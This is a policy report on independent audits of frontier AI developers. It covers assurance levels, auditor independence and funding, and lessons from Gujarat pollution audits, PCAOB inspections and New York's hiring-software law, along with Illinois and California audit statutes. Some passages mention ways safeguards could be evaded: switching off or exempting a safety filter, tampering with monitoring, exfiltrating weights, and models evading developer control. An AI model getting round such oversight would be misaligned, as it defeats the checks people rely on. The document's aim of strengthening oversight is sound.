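| AAL-2 | Longer attacks, repeats of the developer's tests, the live threshold and the list of exempt customers | Exempt customers account for a tenth of traffic | Staff may have hidden a product or a test |
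| AAL-3 | A continuous record of every change to the filter, and access to all internal models | The filter ran at the agreed threshold all year for everyone without an exemption | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Signed evidence from the chips and surprise inspections | No hidden service runs the model without the filter | An unknown method of evasion may exist |

At AAL-1, the filter catches 98 per cent of the test requests, so the claim looks sound. At AAL-2, the auditor learns that a tenth of traffic never passes through the filter. If harmful requests are spread evenly across customers, the filter catches only 0.9 × 98, or about 88 per cent, of the total, so the claim is false even though the AAL-1 auditor made no mistake. The developer could then limit its claim to customers without an exemption, and an AAL-3 auditor could monitor whether the narrower claim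 stays true.

### Which level, for whom and when

In the February 2026 version, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest this group could include any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They don't say who should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4, but they want the leading companies to start pilots urgently.

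| Level | Estimated cost | When the authors thought it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal's cost figures are loose estimates, and its 2027 dates assume that significant investment begins soon. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but it covers a much narrower subject than an AAL-2 audit would.

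AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't ready, partly because it is very hard to prove that a company has left nothing out. A dangerous act can be small, such as disabling a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting, which compares the work a company declares with the capacity of its chips, can limit the size of a hidden project. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 98 per cent of their use over 90 days, the missing 2 per cent equals 2,000 chips running for the whole period. That may be too little to secretly train a leading model from scratch, but switching off a filter takes almost no computing power.

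Auditors also need to verify sensitive information without exposing it. One possible tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. In principle, a company could publish a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its filter, then prove that the filter with that fingerprint had screened a particular answer, while keeping the filter secret. These proofs still take too much computing to use at scale. Another method runs tests inside protected hardware so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried it, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

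The remaining obstacle is continuous monitoring, which is needed because a company can change its safeguards almost instantly after an inspection. Some proposed remedies need no new technology. Auditors could work inside the company permanently, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks, and background checks could reduce the risk of leaks.

### Independence and payment

The independence rules get stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor makes standard disclosures of its conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor must also observe cooling-off periods, have a range of clients, and publish its terms of engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

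At every level, the fee must not depend on the result, and audit firms should keep their auditing strictly separate from consulting. Lead auditors should not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and other team members must disclose theirs. Many AI experts own such shares, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. For similar reasons, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors when a long cooling-off period is impractical.

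The rule about spreading income across clients is also hard to apply. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees is considered a threat to its independence. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get 16.7 per cent from each, which is over both limits. The paper suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of work.

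The paper favors payment models that remove direct financial dependence on the audited company, so AAL-3 needs a new source of money as well as new technology. Insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Regulators could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. The paper finds too little evidence to recommend any of these, but calls for progress by the end of 2026.

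The auditor should choose its own methods and be able to widen its inquiry if it finds something unexpected. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but there should be a record of its comments. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. This gives the company a reason to cooperate that a note about missing evidence might not.

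### Who would check the auditors

Under the proposed accreditation scheme, individual auditors would first show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then qualify in specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risk. Organisations could get accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would help train new auditors.

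A separate nonprofit body would set standards and inspect the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of US listed companies. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. It could also withdraw accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases for enforcement. Governments would approve its standards, and a substantial share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

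Creating such a body would take legislation. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of audits. They would also protect auditors from some lawsuits, since a developer might sue over an honest finding that lowered its share price. Only auditors who followed good practice would be protected, and the protection should not create a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

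### AVERI and its funders

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit behind the paper. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that by its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits, so it won't profit directly if companies have to buy them, though Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

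Brundage lists the donors as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company, Sympatico Ventures, and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides a majority of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free credits for their models. This disclosure is better than that of many institutes, but some donors have an interest in the outcome. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, sells AI insurance and writes standards that auditors could check its customers against.

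Scholl attacks the scheme Fathom has campaigned for, which would give certified developers liability protection. He also rejects its premise that government-licensed private verifiers can keep the facts out of politics, pointing out that vaccines are safe and the evidence hasn't kept them out of politics. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse liability protection, and they warn that granting it broadly in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. Like Fathom, they prefer private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough experts and that one institution shouldn't hold all the power over AI oversight.

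### Can the scale work?

Deep access could make an auditor dependent on the company. An AAL-3 auditor would spend years among the same staff, perhaps using the company's laptops and computing power, and would lose a large contract if the relationship ended. The proposed safeguards are several auditors, outside payment, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. These are good safeguards, but most start at AAL-3. At AAL-2, the level that leading developers are meant to reach first, the company may still choose and pay an auditor that spends months on its systems. Even an unpaid evaluator can worry about losing access, as METR admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry.

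The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI. If an AAL-3 audit needed 30 full-time staff, ten developers would use 300, possibly the whole field. Kahn adds that the companies under audit often hire qualified people away with lucrative offers. Brundage told him that "dream teams" could combine staff from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities. This should work for AAL-1, where one specialist can test the model while another reads the documents. It is less convincing for AAL-3, where someone has to understand how all the parts fit together. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a FAR.AI report, suggests that better tools could speed up the analysis and make deeper access easier to grant. The report accepts that the field couldn't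 meet demand for the highest levels immediately, and warns that requiring too many audits too soon would encourage auditors to cut corners.

People could also mistake a level for a safety grade. An AAL-3 audit may conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, while a safe company may have had only an AAL-1 audit. According to the proposal, companies are likely to fix many problems before auditors publish, so most published conclusions may be favourable and "AAL-3" could start to sound like praise. To prevent this confusion, the proposal requires every report to state its scope, level, conclusion and reservations, with a standard summary for the public. Advertisers would probably mention only the level, so the inspection body could forbid companies to mention it without giving the auditor's conclusion beside it.

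A higher assurance level also can't make up for poor tests. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers still can't evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results vary more as evaluators move from one model to whole systems and groups of agents. Audits of whole companies are therefore most useful for questions that auditors can settle from records, such as whether staff followed a release rule. An AAL-4 auditor might prove that a company ran every test it promised, even if those tests fail to predict how its models will behave.

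The levels also don't determine what happens after a bad result. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen's view that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, large customers and investors will demand audits, and they want governments to require them when buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Customers can refuse to buy from a company that fails, but some developers sell little or nothing to outside customers, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone would affect them.

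Compulsory audits could also help the largest companies. According to Broadband Breakfast, a CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established firms from competition. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but could use up much of a start-up's budget. The paper acknowledges that some small companies might cancel a product because they couldn't manage even a low-level audit. It proposes letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would spare harmless start-ups, but developers could lobby the regulators for them.

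## Who chooses and pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat, company accounts and hiring software in New York

Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for the deepest AI audits, but found too little evidence to recommend a funding source. There is better evidence on pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which polluting factories no longer chose or paid their own auditors.

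### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, the factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends its report to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and the prices suggest that many did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably never took all the measurements.

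The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
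4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with its repeat:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

The standard deviation measures how much readings of that pollutant vary. If an auditor reports 140 units of dust, the repeat reading is 240 and the standard deviation is 100, the error is −1. The researchers then averaged the errors, giving water and air equal weight. A reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low, so the score was better for identifying auditors who understated their clients' pollution than for identifying careless ones.

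Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. They found about 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. For dust, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have chosen figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

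Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to 5. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings, so some auditors were probably still inventing figures.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain the pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over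 ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of those against plants only slightly over it, so an honest report gave a slightly dirty plant little reason to change. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the readings were real.

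### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, because the sample was too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants to which they had been randomly assigned. This rules out the explanation that better auditors volunteered for the better-paid work. It also makes it unlikely that the extra money alone improved their work, since a firm could have spent it on all its audits.

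Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect, but it isn't experimental, because every auditor under the new rules moved to the new pay scheme at the same time. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the scheme began, while plants under the old rules had no such jump. The timing makes it likely that the pay scheme had an effect, though something else could have changed at that moment. The evidence for a separate effect of repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors became somewhat more accurate at plants under the old rules after they learned that the colleges had started checking there too.

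Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it. The old system already forced rotation through its three-year limit, but a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and 29 per cent of readings were still false.

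The reform didn't increase participation. In both years, between a quarter and a little over a third of plants in each group submitted no audit, some claiming that the rules didn't apply to them. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

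### Company accounts after Enron

American financial audit took a different course after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. The partner who leads an audit has to hand over to a colleague after five years, but Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of this. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of its independent directors now hires the auditor instead of its managers.

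The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Its best-known measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion.

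| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). A dash marks an unconfirmed figure. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC, which together audit about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives 2025 deficiency rates of 5 per cent for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG.

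In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) explains that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were materially misstated. For example, an auditor can fail to check a warehouse that was as full as the company said. The inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate doesn't describe all audits.

Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the PCAOB found deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and in 3 of 64 a year later. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000. The firms may have done better audits, or the board may have changed its methods or become more lenient.

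The board may have become more lenient. Ellis (2026) writes that it is under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate, and that its leadership has been replaced and its budget cut. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. But enforcement is separate from inspection, and the deficiency rate had started to fall in 2024, before the change of leadership. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) also reports that the board's inspectors still found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, though that was down from more than 75 per cent.

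These rates don't measure how well the independence rules work, because there was no comparable group of listed companies whose auditors were exempt. The bans on other services and the rotation of partners applied throughout the period, while the Big Four's rate more than doubled and then fell by over two thirds, so something else must explain those swings. Gujarat's regulator could learn whether an auditor was right because the colleges measured the same chimney again. The PCAOB's inspectors mostly review the auditor's work rather than audit the company again, so they learn more about the auditor's diligence than about whether the accounts are true.

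### Hiring software in New York

New York City applied compulsory outside audits to commercial AI in July 2023 under Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer can't use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

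The auditor has to be independent. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the auditors, describes an independent auditor as an outside expert with no financial stake in the tool's success or the employer's finances. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit fee doesn't count as a stake. The definition therefore excludes an auditor who owns shares in the software company, but not one who softens a report to keep a client.

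The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for closer scrutiny. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, provided the employer publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

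A standard formula doesn't guarantee comparable audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors may leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the choice, and that the rules largely let them decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched for the audits of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since they may not use hiring software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs because its score isn't the main factor in their decisions. Two employers could use identical software and disagree about whether they need an audit, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge either. *Null Compliance* calls this situation "null compliance"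 because the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may also reflect employers' choices about what to publish. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 70 with good results publish them and only one of the 30 with bad results does, readers will see 20 good audits out of 21. The penalties give employers a reason to withhold bad results. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the people suing.

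*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law makes the employer responsible for getting an audit, but the vendor usually holds the training data and the working parts of the system. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law requires only a report from an auditor, so auditors who wanted to reduce discrimination had to look for other ways to help clients, such as advising on design. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts this kind of mix of auditing and advice for listed companies, because an auditor that helped design a system may end up judging its own advice.

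The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, in which DCWP had found only one. DCWP relied on complaints to find offenders, yet 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

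The law firm DLA Piper advises employers on such laws, so it has some interest in stressing the risk, but the difference between the one problem the city found and the 17 the Comptroller found is hard to dismiss. It is also a small example of why repeat checks are useful, because without the Comptroller's check, 31 of 32 audits would have seemed fine from the city's figures.

### Few clients, costly access and no settled measure

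Central payment is the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to adapt to AI developers. Lawmakers can regulate the fee directly, as Illinois has, or collect the money from developers and let an outside body pay the auditors. If six developers each paid $1.5 million a year, the fund would receive $9 million. Six AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would leave $3 million for repeat tests, though $1 million is the lowest estimate for such an audit. Even with a fund, evaluators would still fear losing access if developers could refuse an auditor.

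Random assignment is harder in AI because there are so few auditors and clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing much the same work. Suppose only five organisations can audit a leading developer's cybersecurity. If two have sold it other services and one is busy, only two are left in the draw, and the developer can probably guess which will be chosen. The auditor will also expect to audit the same company again. A draw still keeps the developer from picking the more lenient of the two, but it removes much less of the pressure on the auditor than it did in Gujarat.

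Duflo and colleagues thought a small market might have one advantage, since auditors with well-known names have more to lose from a bad report. Citing recent American history, they added that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

They also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This suits AI because an auditor may need weeks to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, whereas a pollution auditor spends about a day at a plant on each visit. Changing auditors every year would waste much of that work and expose the company's secrets to more people. European law limits how long one auditor can serve a large online platform, and a developer could likewise change its lead auditor every few years. But if the developer chose each replacement, rotation would probably do as little as it did under Gujarat's old system.

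Repeat measurement depends on an agreed method. The engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and could compare the results with a legal limit. AISI and OpenAI had no common method for testing GPT-6 Astra, and their different tasks gave very different results. Paying AISI for agreeing with OpenAI would have penalised it for finding something new.

Even identical tests give different results by chance. If an auditor sees 30 failures in 100 runs and a checker sees 22, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If they see 300 and 220 failures in 1,000 runs each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore require many runs on a saved copy of the same model with the same settings, and the pay should depend only on the parts of an audit that another team can repeat. Checks of records,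 such as whether a developer ran a test before the date it claimed, suit this kind of pay better than judgements about how dangerous a model is.

The ban on selling other services needs no measurement, so developers and evaluators could adopt it now, though it would cost some evaluators income. Apollo, for example, has a monitoring product and would have to choose between selling it to a developer and auditing that developer.

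New York's experience suggests that if a law requires AI audits but lets developers decide which models it covers, nobody can tell whether an unaudited model needed an audit. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a list of the companies and models that need audits, with the date each report is due, and by keeping all the reports in one place.

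## State law in the United States: compulsory audits in Illinois and voluntary verification in California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says has no equivalent in California or New York law. Illinois will also publish a list of the developers that have registered under the law, so outsiders there will have more information than job seekers in New York City do. California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September, but neither requires developers to hire one.

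### Which developers Illinois covers

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained or started to train a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions and thresholds closely match those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so a company that counts as large in one state will usually do so in all three.

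Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with a very capable model and no customers doesn't need an audit unless it belongs to a group with enough revenue. A company whose revenue falls from $510 million to $490 million no longer needs one the following year, even if its models have become more dangerous. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

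The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. An auditor therefore has no mandate to examine biased hiring software or the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

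From 1 January 2027, a large developer must keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The statement names the company's main owners, and the company pays its share of the cost of running the act. The agency publishes a list of companies that have filed, so if a company wrongly considers itself exempt, a journalist can see that it is missing and ask why. Operating without a statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

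### Choosing and paying the auditor

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this test by bringing in specialists. Illinois doesn't license auditors or approve them in advance, so the company that hires an auditor is the first to judge its competence.

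Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, and the fee can't depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may keep the same one indefinitely. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry about this arrangement, and Illinois has no equivalent of the repeat measurements that exposed false reports in Gujarat.

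The act doesn't define "financial interest". A supplier doesn't obviously have a financial interest in its customer, so the clause may let an auditor evaluate model-monitoring software that it sold to the developer. Audits must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally require independence in a wider sense. But the act doesn't name these standards, so a developer and its auditor could reasonably disagree with the attorney general about which ones apply.

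### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. This gives the auditor a legal right to non-public records, which none of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilots had. The limits of that right are less clear, because the act mentions materials but not staff interviews or access to the models, and it does not specify who settles disputes about what is necessary.

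A developer that held back important records would risk a penalty, though. The attorney general can seek one from a company that fails to have an audit performed as the act requires, and could argue that an audit without the necessary records doesn't qualify.

To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of materials. These limits are sensible for a file that describes how to steal a model's weights, but they would seriously hinder a review of 2,000 pages of test logs, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare distant entries or to defend its conclusions a year later.

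Employees who speak to the auditor also have less protection than they might expect. The act bars retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, the emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not against those who report to the outside auditor. The state's general whistleblower law may offer some protection, but after OpenAI's dismissals of September 2026, a cautious employee might want a lawyer's advice before answering an auditor's questions frankly. Adding the auditor to the list would be a small amendment.

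### What "substantially complied" tests

The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must both publish and follow its framework, so the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the framework as well as the act.

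The audit checks whether a company kept its own safety commitments, not whether its models are safe. Suppose company A promises not to release a model that correctly answers more than 40 per cent of a set of questions about biological weapons. It then releases a model that answers 35 per cent correctly. Company B sets its limit at 20 per cent and releases a model that scores 25 per cent on the same questions. The auditor should report a material deviation at company B and none at company A, although company A's model scored higher.

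A developer can therefore make its audits easier to pass by promising less. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass a company that raises its limit just before a launch. But the act sets no minimum strictness for the limit, and the auditor cannot set one. Brundage and colleagues wanted audits against outside standards partly for this reason.

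Besides judging compliance, the auditor's report must explain what happened in each material deviation and why, and give any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety can object to a launch but can't delay it. The Illinois audit checks whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz complained nobody in OpenAI's pilots would do.

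The same section of the act requires companies to publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor has to examine compliance with these rules too. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different section, outside the audit's stated scope. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own incident response procedure, but the act doesn't expressly require it to check whether the company reported the incident to the state.

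### Who gets to read the report

The report must describe the auditor's method, the kinds of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

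These grounds are narrower than the "non-public information" that OpenAI could remove from the Hugging Face report, but nobody outside the developer has to approve a redaction. The attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an express right to read it.

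Suppose the auditor finds that a developer's monitoring system was off for eleven weeks. The developer redacts the duration and the system's name on cybersecurity grounds, so the public copy mentions only an interruption in "a security control". The state sees the same text and can't tell whether the interruption lasted an hour or eleven weeks. The auditor knows, but the act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements and gives the auditor no separate right to inform the state.

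The legislature exempted any unredacted report in officials' possession from public-records requests, so it seems to have expected them to hold one sometimes. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, and the attorney general could probably obtain one during a lawsuit. But the attorney general would need grounds to sue, and the best grounds may be in the redacted passages. The ban on false statements helps a little, since a summary that concealed a serious finding could be unlawful, but someone would still have to notice the concealment.

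A simple amendment could let the attorney general read the full report on the developer's premises. Few more people would learn the company's secrets, and the public-records exemption already protects any copy the state keeps.

### The price of ignoring the act

Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. If an audit costs about $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately deep one, a developer that skips its first audit would risk a fine no larger than the fee it saved. It would also face bad publicity, and perhaps a second penalty for having no report to publish. The $3 million maximum makes repeatedly skipping audits irrational for most companies, though it is only 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue.

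The act penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so an auditor's finding that it did so could lead to a lawsuit. The act doesn't require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and a finding that the framework is too weak has no legal consequence.

### California designates verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them

California already had a law, SB 53 of 2025, that is much like the Illinois act but doesn't require an outside audit. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, is now Anthropic's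 chief global affairs officer. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who might carry out an outside audit.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for obtaining it. An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, its proposed tests and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

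Each year, a designated verifier must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take account of poor adherence to standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence. The act does not specify how serious these problems must be to justify suspending or ending a designation, or whether a suspended verifier may finish work it has begun.

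SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer gets little legal benefit from taking part. If someone sues over harm from its AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

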